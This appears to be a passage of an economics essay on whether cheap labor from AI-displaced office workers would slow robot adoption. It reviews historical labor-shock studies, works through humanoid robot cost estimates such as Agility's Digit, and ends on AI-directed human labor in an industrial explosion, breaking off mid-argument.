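The timing of the gap does not fit one explanation Hornbeck and Naidu considered, that the flood simply forced planters to replace old equipment. In that case the gap should have appeared at once and then closed as other counties replaced theirs, but the opposite happened. The flood did not make the soil richer either, since cotton and corn yields barely changed. Counties near other large Southern rivers, which did not flood, showed no similar shift.

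The study has two main weaknesses. County wage data don't exist for the period, so nobody can calculate how much extra machinery a given rise in pay led to. By 1970 the counties had also been through the Depression, a world war and the civil rights era, any of which could have affected some counties differently from others. The 1940 figures are therefore more reliable than the later ones.

The planters don't seem to have gained from the new machines. Land values did not jump after the flood, and planters had fought hard to get their workers back. Cheap labor was more profitable for them, and machinery was their second choice once those workers had left. One of the largest plantation companies tried tractors in the early 1930s but did not adopt them until the Second World War, because the public disapproved of putting people out of work.

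### Tomatoes and the end of the bracero program

The bracero program brought Mexican men to the United States for seasonal farm work from 1942 to 1964. The government ended it largely to improve pay and conditions for American farm workers. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states that were more and less exposed to the loss of almost half a million braceros, and detected no effect on the labor market for American farm workers. Losing so many workers should have raised pay if growers had kept producing the same crops in the same way.

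Growers changed their methods and their crops. The best-known example is California's processing tomatoes, the kind used for canning and ketchup. Engineers and plant breeders at the University of California had already developed a harvesting machine and a tomato tough enough to withstand it. Machines picked about 4% of the crop in 1964 and about 95% by 1968.

This case shows why wages can be a poor guide to how employers respond. Ending the program changed almost everything about tomato farming but had no visible effect on pay. When a machine is ready to buy, pay can't rise much above the break-even wage before employers switch to the machine, and when labor is cheap, they don't buy it.

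San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, used a text search to match patents to crops and found that after farms lost the braceros, patents rose sharply for the crops that had depended on them most. The rise was steepest for the most labor-intensive tasks. Judging by farm values, owners still seem to have lost overall, as the Mississippi planters had. The study compared only sixteen crops, so one or two unusual ones could strongly influence the result. A patent also doesn't guarantee that anyone built or bought the machine.

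Hornbeck and Naidu think the flood was too small to prompt new inventions, because the few dozen counties it affected were a small part of the national market inventors sell to. The end of the bracero program affected growers in many states at once. Office workers displaced by AI would change the supply of labor across whole countries, so they would probably affect inventors as well as the employers who buy machines.

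### Minimum wages, ageing workers and robots

Evidence on robots themselves is more recent. The most direct estimate for a rich country, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, is that a 10% rise in the minimum wage raises robot adoption in American manufacturing by roughly 8%. Adoption probably responds more strongly to labor costs than that figure suggests, because a higher minimum wage raises pay mainly for people who earned less than the new minimum. A 10% rise therefore adds much less than 10% to a typical factory's wage bill.

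Chinese manufacturers were also more likely to start importing robots where the minimum wage rose more. Fan, Hu and Tang (2021), in *Labor Costs and the Adoption of Robots in China*, found this by linking manufacturers to customs records of imported robots and using differences in local minimum wages. Few Chinese firms imported any robots at the time, and customs records miss the ones made in China, so the study is better evidence that wages affected adoption than of the size of the effect.

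Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Demographics and Automation*, studied ageing instead of pay. Middle-aged people do a large share of manual production work, so an ageing country runs short of them. Countries that aged faster between the early 1990s and 2014 installed more robots per worker, and ageing alone accounted for about 35% of the differences between countries. To rule out that robots or growth had changed the age mix, they also predicted ageing from birth rates decades earlier. But the comparison covers only a few dozen countries, and the fast-ageing ones include Germany, Japan and South Korea, whose car and electronics industries would have bought many robots anyway.

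The shortage was of people in a particular age range, and office workers who lose their jobs in their thirties and forties would fill that gap. If ageing is a large part of why rich countries have bought robots, a wave of these workers could remove much of that incentive, at least until they too became too old for the work.

### US firms and the 1999 agreement with China

In November 1999 the United States and China signed an agreement that was a step toward China joining the World Trade Organization. Until then, American firms with factories in China often had to share ownership with a Chinese partner and buy from local suppliers. These partners and suppliers took part of the savings from low wages. The agreement removed many of these rules, so American firms kept more of the savings. This made Chinese labor cheaper for them even though wages did not fall.

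Bena and Simintzi (2025), in *Machines could not compete with Chinese labor*, studied how this affected the firms' inventions. A US patent consists of numbered claims, each covering a thing or a process. For example, Ford's patent on a method of manufacturing a vehicle consists of process claims, while Apple's patent on a display that doubles as a sensor covers a device. Bena and Simintzi used software to sort the claims and calculated the share that described processes, which are mostly better ways of making existing goods. Among all listed US firms, this share was 26% in 1975 and 37% in 2010, but it stopped rising around 1999.

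They then compared American firms that already had a subsidiary in China with American multinationals that did not, from 1995 to 2004. Bena and Simintzi found that after the agreement, the process share in the firms with Chinese subsidiaries fell by 3 to 3.6 percentage points relative to the others, or 10% to 12% of the typical share. The fall was larger in firms whose Chinese wage bill made up more of their total costs, and smaller in firms that already owned most of their Chinese subsidiary and so had less to gain from the agreement. Both patterns suggest that cheaper labor caused the change.

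Few people expected the agreement. The American negotiator threatened to walk out three times, and a few months earlier US aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. The surprise makes the comparison more reliable, because firms could hardly have planned their research around the deal.

The main weakness is the measure, since a share can fall either because a firm invents fewer processes or because it invents more products. Not every new process saves labor, although Bena and Simintzi find that process claims tend to go with more capital and a smaller share of production workers later on. Cheap Chinese labor shifted the balance of these firms' research, but the drop was only 10% to 12%, so they continued most of their work on production methods.

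### Taiwanese firms and the opposite shift

In November 2001, Taiwan's government lifted its ban on making 122 high-tech products in China, including laptops and mobile phones, but kept the ban on others. In *Does Offshoring Production Reduce Innovation?*, Branstetter, Chen and colleagues (2026) matched the US patents of 484 Taiwanese electronics firms to the products they made and to exports from their Chinese factories. When the new rules led a firm to move 10% more production of a product to China, it had about 4% fewer new patents related to that product.

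Most of the loss was in patents on new products. The number of process patents did not clearly change, so they made up a larger share of the remaining patents. Branstetter and colleagues explain that moving to China made existing laptops and phones so much cheaper to produce that firms could put off replacing them. Engineers still had to adapt production methods to the new factories, so process research continued.

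The two studies conflict less than they seem to. American multinationals were deciding whether to cut production costs at home or move the work abroad. Taiwanese electronics firms mostly built other companies' products to order and competed on price, so they had reason to keep refining their methods wherever the factory was. Neither study can distinguish processes that replace workers from those that make cheap workers more productive. If many of the Taiwanese patents were for processes that make cheap workers more productive, the result would fit Acemoglu's theory that cheap labor encourages such tools.

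The Taiwanese result also depends on the comparison. It is strong when Branstetter and colleagues compare the newly permitted products with products that stayed banned, such as aircraft engine parts and nuclear reactors, an odd comparison for laptops. It disappears when they use products that firms had always been free to make in China. They interpret this as a sign that the policy change caused the effect, since firms that could already offshore had adjusted earlier. A comparison with Japanese and Korean firms working on the same technologies supports their interpretation. By 2007 the Taiwanese firms' patents in these areas had grown only about half as much as their rivals', though by 2011 the gap was no longer statistically clear.

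The firms moved some of the lost research to other products. They patented more in products that the policy had not affected but that used similar technology, presumably because engineers transferred to them. A robotics company facing an influx of cheap warehouse labor could likewise move its engineers to robots for surgery or mining.

### Canadian firms and the payoff to research

Firms can also use cheap foreign labor by buying parts made with it. Gu, Lileeva and Trefler (2026), in *On the Negative Consequences of Low-Wage Offshoring for Innovation*, followed 6,024 Canadian manufacturers from 2002 to 2011, when the quality of parts from China and other low-wage countries was improving greatly. They used the quality improvements in each product to isolate changes in imports that the Canadian firms had not caused. Buying more parts from low-wage countries cut spending on research and development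 by 15% over the period. About half of the drop came from firms that trimmed existing research and half from firms that never started any.

Their explanation is that the payoff to research is the difference between what a firm earns with its next product and what it earns with its present one:

**Payoff to research = profit from the new product − profit from the old product**

Suppose a firm earns $100 from its old product and would earn $160 from a new one, so the research to develop the new one is worth $60. Cheap parts add $30 to the profit on the old product, which is built largely from simple components, but only $10 to the profit on the new one, which needs advanced components made at home. The firm is better off either way, but its research is now worth only $40.

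The same reasoning applies to robots. When pay falls, a warehouse that uses people gains more than one that uses machines. This narrows the gap in profit between them and reduces the reward for developing a better machine, even if warehouses are thriving.

Larger firms can escape the effect, because cheaper parts let them sell more and spread the cost of research over more units. Gu and colleagues found that non-multinational firms accounted for the whole decline in research, though their estimates for multinationals are imprecise. Their study supports the idea that cheap labor can slow invention, but it counts all research, so it doesn't show how much research on labor-saving machines was lost. It also covers only firms that imported goods in 2002 and were still in business in 2011.

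### New arrivals and automation patents in Germany

Research on migration comes closest to the situation of displaced office workers, because it studies places where labor suddenly became more plentiful. After the Cold War, large numbers of people of German descent moved to Germany from the former Soviet Union and eastern Europe. The government assigned them places to live, so some regions gained workers for reasons that had little to do with local industry.

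In *Labor Supply and Automation Innovation*, Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler (2024) found that each extra immigrant worker per 1,000 manual and unskilled workers reduced a region's automation patents by 0.05, so a 2% increase in these workers would mean one patent fewer. The effect was strongest about two years after the immigrants arrived and appeared only in industries with many low-skilled workers. Like most studies of its kind, the study compares regions, so it would miss any response to total arrivals by firms that sold machines nationwide.

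Purchases of machinery seem to follow the same pattern. Bena and Simintzi cite work by the economist Ethan Lewis, one of the three who studied the braceros, showing that American factories invested less in machinery where immigration had brought in more low-skilled workers. The German and American results are the most relevant to the crowding argument, and both show that an influx of workers can slow automation within a few years. But the influxes were fairly small, and the newcomers arrived in economies where most people's jobs were secure.

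### Why China buys so many robots

China is the obvious counterexample. Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, or 54% of the world total of 542,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association. American factories installed about 34,000. China's share rose to 59% in 2025, according to Candelon and Asséo.

China's size explains some of the difference, but the federation also counted 470 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in China in 2023, compared with 295 in the United States. Factory pay in Chinese cities averaged roughly $6 an hour that year. If wages alone determined robot use, China would have had far fewer robots per worker than the United States. Atkinson (2023), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, calculated that Chinese manufacturers used about twelve times as many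 robots as American ones after adjusting for the difference in wages.

Rising wages explain part of the growth in China's robot installations. In 2000 Chinese factory wages were about 25 cents an hour, a fiftieth of what American manufacturers paid in total compensation, according to a report for Congress that Bena and Simintzi quote. Average yearly pay in urban manufacturing rose from about 8,750 yuan in 2000 to nearly 104,000 in 2023, according to official figures. Robot installations rose alongside pay, from only about 15,000 in 2010.

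A robot bought today will do work that people could otherwise be paid to do for several years, so employers have to consider future pay as well as current pay. If a machine lasts five years and breaks even at $30 an hour, it is worth buying when pay is $27 and rises 10% a year, because pay will average about $33 over the machine's life. If pay instead starts at $34 and falls 10% a year, it will average about $28, and the machine will lose money even though it is cheaper than workers at first. Chinese manufacturers had good reason to expect pay to rise. In an economy where office workers were crowding into physical jobs, employers would expect pay to fall and might stop buying robots before it had fallen very far.

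Government support lowered the price of robots in China. The national plan Made in China 2025, published in 2015, made robotics a priority, and many provinces and cities subsidized firms that bought or built robots. Subsidies can lead factories to buy robots they would not have bought otherwise, so some Chinese installations are weak evidence that robots paid for themselves.

Scale also makes each robot cheaper to use. The engineering work to install a robot costs about the same whether the factory makes ten thousand phones or ten million, and Chinese factories often have very long production runs. A large home market has also given local robot makers the volume to cut prices. These advantages can outweigh low pay. A robot that works at half a person's pace, costs $60,000 a year and runs for 4,000 hours breaks even with a worker who costs $30 an hour. If it costs $20,000 and runs for 6,000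 hours, the break-even wage drops to about $6.70.

Chinese firms bought more robots as labor became more expensive, which is consistent with the idea that low pay discourages automation. But the Chinese case also shows that low pay isn't enough to prevent it. A government that wanted robots for strategic reasons could use the same methods while its own displaced workers were looking for jobs.

### How long the delays were

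Delays were shorter where a suitable machine was ready. California's tomato growers mechanized almost completely in about four years because a working harvester already existed. The Mississippi planters took more than a decade to become clearly more mechanized than their neighbors because the cotton picker was not ready. In 1970, counties that had kept their cheap labor still had less than half as much machinery as flooded ones, though other causes had probably added to the gap by then.

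As a rough guide, the estimate from American minimum wages implies that robot purchases change by about 0.8% for each 1% change in pay. If pay fell by 18%, as Kording and Marinescu's baseline model implies, purchases would be about 15% lower. In a market growing by 20% a year, sales would make up that loss in less than a year. If pay fell from $30 to $10, purchases would be about 58% lower, and the same growth would take nearly five years to make up the loss.

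| Fall in pay | Delay if purchases change 0.8% per 1% change in pay | Delay if the response is twice as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Under 1 year | Just under 2 years |
| 67% ($30 to $10) | Nearly 5 years | Nearly 10 years |

The larger figures are much less certain than the smaller ones because minimum wages rarely change by close to two-thirds. The calculation also doesn't account for companies canceling research and gaining less experience while sales are low, both of which would lengthen the delay.

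### Whether the estimates apply to general-purpose robots

All these studies compare employers with one another while labor was still expensive somewhere. Planters in the Mississippi Delta could buy tractors that manufacturers had developed for farmers elsewhere, and the American firms that moved work to China still had competitors at home with reason to automate. If AI lowered pay for physical work in most rich countries at once, fewer employers would have reason to pay for better machines. In the model that Gu and colleagues use, cheap parts likewise affect research across the whole economy more than a comparison between firms can detect. For this reason, the estimates of how much labor costs affect automation are probably too low.

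But these estimates come from machines that cost about as much as the workers they replaced, so a modest change in pay could change an employer's decision. If robot work fell to $2 an hour, employers would buy robots whether people cost $10 or $30, and wages would have almost no effect on the choice. The estimates therefore apply best to the years in which robots are nearly competitive.

AI could also make cheap labor less of a deterrent to invention. In these studies, firms cut research because engineers were expensive and the expected reward had fallen. If AI did much of the design and testing, a company could afford to develop a robot for a smaller market, though it would still have to pay for prototypes, factories and trials on real sites.

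Tractors spread slowly in the South partly because planters still needed workers to pick cotton, the one task machines could not do. A robot that could plant, weed and pick would remove that reason for keeping workers, but one that could not pick would face the same problem as the tractor. Hotels, hospitals and building sites all have tasks that may likewise require employers to keep workers. An employer who needs a cleaner on site for the tenth of the work that a robot cannot do will probably have the same cleaner do some of the rest, especially if the cleaner is low-paid.

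## What an hour of robot work costs

Low pay delays robots most when robots and people cost about the same, so its effect in 2026 depends on how close the two costs are. Minevich (2026), in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, compares estimates of $2 an hour from the consultancy Roland Berger, $10 to $12 from the bank JPMorgan, and more than $35 from reports on early industrial deployments. Some cover only the cost of keeping a robot running, while others add the machine, its installation and human supervision. They are also based on very different numbers of working hours.

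### What each estimate counts

The $2 figure comes from Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) and applies to an advanced humanoid that the firm expects to cost $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035. According to Minevich, it covers energy, software, a network connection and scheduled maintenance, but not buying or leasing the robot. If the 2035 price is right, a $30,000 robot that lasts five years would add only $3 an hour at 2,000 hours of work a year, or $1 at 6,000. But Agility Robotics charges about $200,000 for a humanoid in 2026, which would add $20 or nearly $7 an hour over the same lifespan and working hours.

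Customers also pay more than $2 an hour for running costs alone. Agility charges about $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, which is nearly $6 an hour for a robot that works 120 hours a week and $17 for one that works 40. The service costs Agility only about $15,000 a year, or $2.40 an hour at 120 hours a week, according to *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), an investor's reading of the company's accounts. So $2 is a reasonable guess at what a manufacturer, rather than its customer, spends to keep a busy robot running.

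An example from Minevich shows how to arrive at a figure like JPMorgan's. A $90,000 industrial robot that works 2,000 hours a year for five years costs $9 an hour, and maintenance and other expenses bring that close to $12. If the robot works only 1,000 hours a year, the $9 doubles to $18. JPMorgan also estimates that matching one worker takes about two humanoids, so at its hourly figure, an hour's worth of human work would cost $20 to $24.

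The figures above $35 come from early deployments, which Minevich says often involve little running time and a lot of human supervision. If one person who costs $35 an hour supervises four robots, that adds almost $9 to the hourly cost of each robot.

### What Agility charges

Agility makes Digit, a two-legged robot that carries plastic bins around warehouses and factories. In September 2026 the company published its prices in a securities filing, before a merger that put it on the stock market. A customer can lease a Digit for $8,500 a month or buy one outright (Crowe 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*).

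| | Lease | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at the start | $25,000 | $220,000 |
| Paid each year | $102,000 | $36,000 |
| Total over five years | $535,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost per hour, 40 hours a week | $51 | $38 |
| Cost per hour, 120 hours a week | $17 | $13 |

Buying looks cheaper, but the table leaves out interest on the $220,000, and the buyer loses money if the robot wears out early. Sankar suspects that some earlier Digits wore out early. Agility wrote off $2.8 million in 2025, mostly on a group of assets made up largely of robots at customers' sites.

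In the filing, Agility compares Digit with an American worker who costs $30.50 an hour including benefits. To break even, a leased Digit has to work about 67 hours a week and a purchased one about 50, so a single 40-hour shift isn't enough for either. Sankar uses a lower benchmark of $24 to $28 an hour, which is the median American warehouse laborer's wage of about $18.38 plus either payroll taxes and benefits or a staffing agency's markup. Against a $26 worker, the leased robot has to work about 79 hours a week.

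Agility assumes that its Digit robot works 120 hours a week, or 20 hours a day for six days, and says a buyer recovers the purchase price in 1.1 years. Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, pointed out that this leaves out the $20,000 installation fee and the $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. With both included, payback still takes only about 1.4 years. If the robot works the same hours at half a person's pace, payback takes nearly four years. At half pace for 40 hours a week, the robot never pays for itself, because it saves about $32,000 of labor a year, less than the $36,000 yearly fee.

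Few workplaces need a robot for 120 hours every week. Sankar notes that a site might run several shifts a day before Christmas and one a day in February, while the lease costs the same all year. A warehouse that uses its robot 120 hours a week for half the year and 40 for the other half pays about $26 per hour of use.

Agility also assumes that the cost of a worker rises by 5% a year. On that assumption, Digit replaces about $1.1 million of labor over five years and 31,000 hours. If displaced office workers pushed the cost of a warehouse worker down to $10 an hour, the same hours of labor would cost $310,000, less than the $400,000 that the robot costs to buy and run.

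These prices have had little testing in the market. Agility's net sales in 2025 were only $1.8 million, and nearly two-thirds came from parties with ties to the company. The only actual sale price Sankar found in the filing was about $210,000 per robot, for five robots bought by an investor. Agility's largest order, 1,000 robots on a three-year lease, comes with warrants that let the customer buy Agility shares on set terms, so the customer is effectively paying less than $8,500 a month. Agility's cost of goods sold was 2.5 times its net sales in 2025, so early customers may be getting robots for less than they cost to make.

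### How much pace matters

All the hourly costs given so far for Digit assume that it works as fast as a person. The next table gives the break-even wage for a leased Digit at other speeds.

| Hours a week | Human pace | Three-quarters pace | Half pace | Quarter pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $51 | $69 | $103 | $206 |
| 80 | $26 | $34 | $51 | $103 |
| 120 | $17 | $23 | $34 | $69 |

At half a person's pace, which is roughly what JPMorgan's estimate implies, the $17-an-hour robot costs $34 for each hour's worth of human work, more than Agility's $30.50 figure for a worker. It would have to reach about 56% of a person's pace to break even, or 66% against a $26 worker. A purchased Digit at half pace costs about $26, close enough to the cost of an American warehouse worker that interest or a few breakdowns could determine which is cheaper.

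A robot's throughput relative to a human worker's can rise quickly once it is on site. According to Huxiu, robots from the Chinese company Robotera handled about 100 parcels an hour when they started at a real logistics center, and about 1,200 after half a year of adjustment, roughly the pace of a skilled worker. At the starting pace, a robot that cost $17 an hour would have cost over $200 to do what a skilled worker does in an hour. The published gains do not account for the time engineers spent on the adjustments.

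Better software can make a robot faster, but it cannot add shifts at a warehouse. Minevich describes productivity as a problem for the laboratory and utilization as one for the shop floor. Doubling a robot's speed halves the cost of every job, even for customers who run one shift. Nobody knows yet how often this happens in practice because, according to Huxiu, no customer has published the price, working hours, human interventions and savings together for a single robot project.

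The available figures are incomplete. Figure's robots at BMW worked more than 1,250 hours and moved over 90,000 sheet-metal parts, or about 72 an hour, but Huxiu found no purchase price or count of human interventions. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) reports that Digit has moved more than 100,000 bins at a warehouse in Georgia, where a trial started in late 2023. If a person could move 200 bins an hour, one full-time employee could move 100,000 in 500 hours, or about three months.

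### The same sum where pay is lower

Digit is close to competitive in the United States and far from it almost everywhere else. The table below assumes that Digit is leased and works 120 hours a week. The pay figure for China is the 2023 average for urban factory workers, about $6 an hour. The figures for Mexico, India and Kenya are round numbers meant as rough guides to factory pay, not official statistics, so the results show only roughly how large the gap is.

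| Country | Labor cost per hour | Most a robot could cost per year at human pace | Fall in lease cost needed at human pace | Fall needed at half pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $30.50 | $190,000 | None | 11% |
| China | $6 | $37,000 | 65% | 83% |
| Mexico | $5 | $31,000 | 71% | 85% |
| India | $2 | $12,500 | 88% | 94% |
| Kenya | $1.50 | $9,400 | 91% | 96% |

In India and Kenya, even a free robot would cost more than human labor, because maintaining it at Agility's present costs takes about $15,000 a year. This overstates the problem a little, since local technicians would cost less than American ones. Even so, a cheaper robot would not be enough there, because software, repairs and technician visits would have to get cheaper too.

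Chinese employers can also buy much cheaper humanoids. One leading Chinese manufacturer charged about $25,000 on average in 2025. Spread over 31,000 hours, that is about 80 cents an hour, and maintenance at Agility's cost brings the total to about $3.20. A robot working at half a person's pace would cost $6.40 for the work a person does in an hour, a little more than a Chinese factory worker costs. So if a $25,000 humanoid could do factory work reliably for five years, price would hardly be an obstacle in China. Most of those sold so far are used for research, entertainment or collecting data.

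A robot arm that stays at one bench can be cheaper still. *Models Matter*, the engineering paper from November 2026, tested a single arm on assembly jobs for four industrial companies that trained workers normally do by hand. The arm completed every run in three of the jobs and 98% of runs in the fourth. One job, assembling a gripper for bottling machines, took the arm about four minutes and 20 seconds, compared with a little over a minute for a person.

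The researchers estimate that the system costs $60,000, made up of $40,000 for the arm and its accessories and $20,000 for installation and tooling. Spread over 20,000 hours, that is $3 an hour. The arm works at about a quarter of a person's speed, so it costs about $12 to do the work a person does in an hour. That is less than assembly workers earn in every high-wage country in the study, and less than the minimum wage in Germany and Switzerland.

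In one comparison, China and Mexico are close to break-even, but the wage figures used probably come from a better-paid group than the average factory worker. At a Chinese labor cost of $6 an hour, the arm would cost twice as much as a worker, so its price would have to halve or its speed double to break even.

The $12 is also a best case. Running 24 hours a day, the arm would reach 20,000 hours in a little over two years. On a 40-hour week it would take nearly ten, and an employer would probably want to replace it sooner. If it ran one shift for five years, it would cost about $23 for each hour of human work. The estimate leaves out repairs and supervision. People also had to fix the parts in place and show the arm where each one went. One of the researchers invented the arm, which gives him an interest in the result, though the team published the cycle times behind it.

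### How quickly the cost could fall

Sankar puts the parts for one of Agility's Digit robots at about $150,000 at launch. Agility aims to cut this to $75,000 once it makes 1,000 robots a year and to $30,000 at 10,000 a year. Installing each robot costs Agility another $15,000, and maintaining it for five years costs $75,000. The table adds up these costs and includes no profit for Agility.

| Cost of parts | Five-year cost to Agility | Per hour at 120 hours a week | Per hour at 40 hours a week |
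|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $240,000 | $7.70 | $23 |
| $75,000 | $165,000 | $5.30 | $16 |
| $30,000 | $120,000 | $3.80 | $12 |

Cutting the cost of parts by 80% only halves the total, because installation and maintenance costs do not change. Even a Digit robot with $30,000 of parts, sold at cost and working at half a person's pace, would cost about $7.70 for the work a person does in an hour, more than a Chinese factory worker costs. It would cost much less than an American factory worker if it ran two or three shifts a day.

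The $30,000 target may also take longer to reach than it seems. Agility's illustrative plan has about 7,000 Digits at work in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035. If each robot lasts five years, Agility would have to build an average of about 5,000 a year in the early 2030s, half the output the target requires.

Roland Berger expects the parts for an advanced humanoid to cost about $11,000 in 2035, less than a tenth of what Digit's parts cost today. Actuators, the motor-and-gear units that move the joints, account for about $4,000 of that, and the hands for $1,400. The firm says advanced robot hands now last less than a year in heavy use. It also thinks critical parts such as actuators still have to become 50% to 90% cheaper. American restrictions on Chinese parts could hinder this, since the firm estimates they make some critical components two to three times as expensive.

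#### What experience curves imply

Many manufactured products get cheaper by a fairly steady percentage each time total production doubles. Solar panels have fallen by about 20% per doubling and lithium-ion batteries by about the same. Ford's Model T fell by about 15%. The rule is:

**New cost = old cost × (1 − fall per doubling) ^ (number of doublings)**

At 20% per doubling, a robot that costs $100 an hour falls to $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $33 after five. Agility's targets are a little more optimistic. Going from $75,000 to $30,000 while yearly output grows tenfold means a fall of about 24% with each doubling. At 20%, the parts would cost about $36,000, and at 15% about $44,000. (Strictly, an experience curve counts all the robots ever made, while Agility's targets are for yearly output.)

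By the same rule, total production would have to grow by a different amount in each country before the leased Digit broke even. If the robot works at human pace and its cost falls 20% with each doubling of total production, breaking even in China takes about 4.7 doublings, or 26 times as many robots. It takes about 46 times as many in Mexico, nearly 800 times in India and about 1,900 times in Kenya. A robot that works at half human pace needs about three more doublings in every country, so doubling a robot's speed helps as much as making eight or nine times as many robots.

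The rule can also be used to estimate how far cheaper labor would set robots back. If pay falls by 18%, robot makers need a little less than one extra doubling of total production to catch up. If it falls from $30 to $10 an hour, they need nearly five, or about 30 times as much total production. Early in a new industry, output can double every year or faster, and Chinese companies were already making humanoids by the thousand in 2025. Five doublings might therefore take five years, but they would take much longer if low pay kept employers from buying the robots.

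These figures depend heavily on how fast costs fall. If costs fall by 15% per doubling instead of 20%, reaching the Chinese break-even point takes 88 times as many robots instead of 26 times. Manufacturers have already made most of the easy savings on parts that cars use, such as batteries, and extra demand from humanoids would make little difference to the price of those parts. Installation and repairs depend on people's time, and the cost of that time does not follow the same curve. If humanoid prices fell only as fast as those of ordinary industrial robots, about 5% a year, the 65% fall needed in China would take about 20 years.

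### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2018 the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, forecast that robots would become cheaper than American workers in furniture making in 2023, and cheaper than Kenyan workers in 2034. On price alone, the American date was close. The robot arm in *Models Matter* cost about $30,000 in 2022. At the jobs it can do, it costs $12 to do the work a person does in an hour, which is less than an American assembly worker costs.

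But furniture makers did not replace their workers in 2023, and they still employ hundreds of thousands of Americans. This kind of forecast compares only prices, but much of furniture making involves materials that are hard for machines to handle, such as fabric, foam and wood that varies from piece to piece. The researchers who got the arm to reliably do precise assembly work published their results three years after the forecast date.

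The arm could still match the cost of Kenyan labor by 2034, though that date looks early. To match a worker who costs $1.50 an hour, the arm's cost for the same amount of work would have to fall from $12 by about 23% a year, more than four times as fast as industrial robot prices have fallen since 1995. If the arm worked as fast as a person, that cost would drop to $3 with no change in price, and halving the price would bring it to $1.50.

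RethinkX's bolder forecast is that robot labor will enter the market at well under $10 an hour. At Agility's prices, Digit, which is already on the market, costs $13 to $17 an hour in the best case. Cheaper Chinese humanoids could prove RethinkX right if they become able to do ordinary jobs. The forecast will remain untested until one of them does a full shift of paid work at a published cost.

### Where people stay cheaper

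People have the clearest cost advantage over robots when the work takes only a few hours a day. A restaurant that needed help for three hours every evening would use a leased Digit for about 1,100 hours a year and pay about $98 an hour for it, but it could hire a person for just those three hours. Businesses could share a robot, or a supplier could charge by the job, as Minevich suggests, but someone would still have to pay for the hours it stands idle. Sharing would also be difficult because many small businesses are busy at the same time.

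Robots are expensive for work that changes often because someone has to prepare them for each new job. For the bottling gripper, people spent about eight hours teaching the arm its positions, and the arm practiced for about three more. At the researchers' rate of $100 an hour for engineers, the teaching cost $800. Compared with a worker who costs $30 an hour, the arm saves $18 for each hour of human work it replaces, so it must replace about 44 hours of work to recover the $800. That takes more than a week of running day and night, so a factory that changed products every week would lose money on it. A person can usually learn to handle a similar product from a colleague in much less time. Robots that learn new tasks from a short demonstration would remove most of this cost.

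Low pay makes almost every robot in 2026 uncompetitive. When pay is $10 an hour, a purchased Digit costs more than a worker doing the same work, even if it runs at human pace for 120 hours a week, and so does the robot arm. Low pay also makes robots cheaper to supervise. If the attendant who looks after four robots costs $10 an hour instead of $35, each robot costs about $6 an hour less. That offsets less than a third of the $20 an hour an employer saves on each worker when warehouse pay falls from $30 to $10.

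Adapting an old or cramped site can cost more than the robot saves. Suppose an employer spends $100,000 on fences, wider aisles and new shelving for one robot. Over five years, that adds about $3 an hour if the robot works 120 hours a week, and almost $10 if it works 40. A large warehouse can spread the same cost over 20 robots, but a small shop cannot. The Georgia warehouse where Digit worked was already automated, with mobile robots bringing the bins to Digit.

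Robots that can work safely near people could cut the cost of rebuilding, because employers would need fewer fences and separate areas. In September 2026 Agility unveiled a humanoid designed for this (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). But existing safety rules were written for machines that stay in one place, and Roland Berger expects international standards for humanoids to take at least two to three years. Until regulators and insurers accept robots that walk among staff, an employer with an old building and a few low-paid workers has little reason to rebuild it.

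## How cheap human labor would affect the speed of AI-driven growth

Cheap labor can slow the spread of robots without slowing growth. Suppose a country has 100 physical workers, no robots and an output of 100 units a year. AI takes over desk work, 50 office workers move into physical jobs, and AI instruction makes all 150 people 50% more productive. If there are enough tools for everyone, output rises to 225 units a year, even if pay has fallen so far that nobody buys a robot.

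Growth based on cheap human labor stops when a country runs out of workers, but robots can build more robots. Whether cheap labor lengthens an AI-driven takeoff therefore depends on how much workers can raise output before they become scarce, and on whether capable robots exist by then.

### What people could do under AI direction

An industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical production once robots and factories can build more of themselves without human workers. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar expect it to have three stages:

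- **AI-directed human labor:** Workers carry phones or other sensors, and AI watches what they do and advises them in real time. It also reorganizes factories and coordinates crews on complicated projects. This takes better AI but no new machines, so it can start before robots are much good.
- **Autonomous robot factories:** Robots replace people. No single robot copies itself, but a network of factories makes the machines that make more factories and robots.
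- **Nanotechnology:** Tiny machines do the building, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar think physical production might eventually double in days or weeks.

They expect demand for physical work to drive the development of robots once people are working about as efficiently as they can. So a large supply of workers would make the economy bigger before robots take over the physical work.

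Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain from AI-directed labor at roughly tenfold. They multiply a doubling from better workers, a tripling from better-run firms and a doubling from more manual workers to get 12, then round down. They call the work a rough research note, and each factor looks high.

The doubling of output from better workers is based on the range of pay for American laborers, $13 to $26 an hour, and on studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker. To double output, AI would have to bring the average worker up to the level of the best. It can tell a bricklayer where to put the next brick, but it can't supply a top bricklayer's strength or years of practice. There is some evidence that guidance helps. INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which AI guidance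 raised the productivity of nearly 6,000 shoppers for the grocery service Instacart. But experience strongly affected who gained most, and a former accountant would have no experience of physical work.

The tripling from better-run firms is the largest factor and probably the least well supported. The top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, but many of them also have newer machines, better products and more customers, which AI advice can't give to every competitor at once. They probably hire the best workers too, so the estimate may count some of the same gain twice.

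New manual workers would need equipment. In a standard production function with a labor exponent of 0.6, doubling the number of workers without adding equipment raises output by only about 52%.

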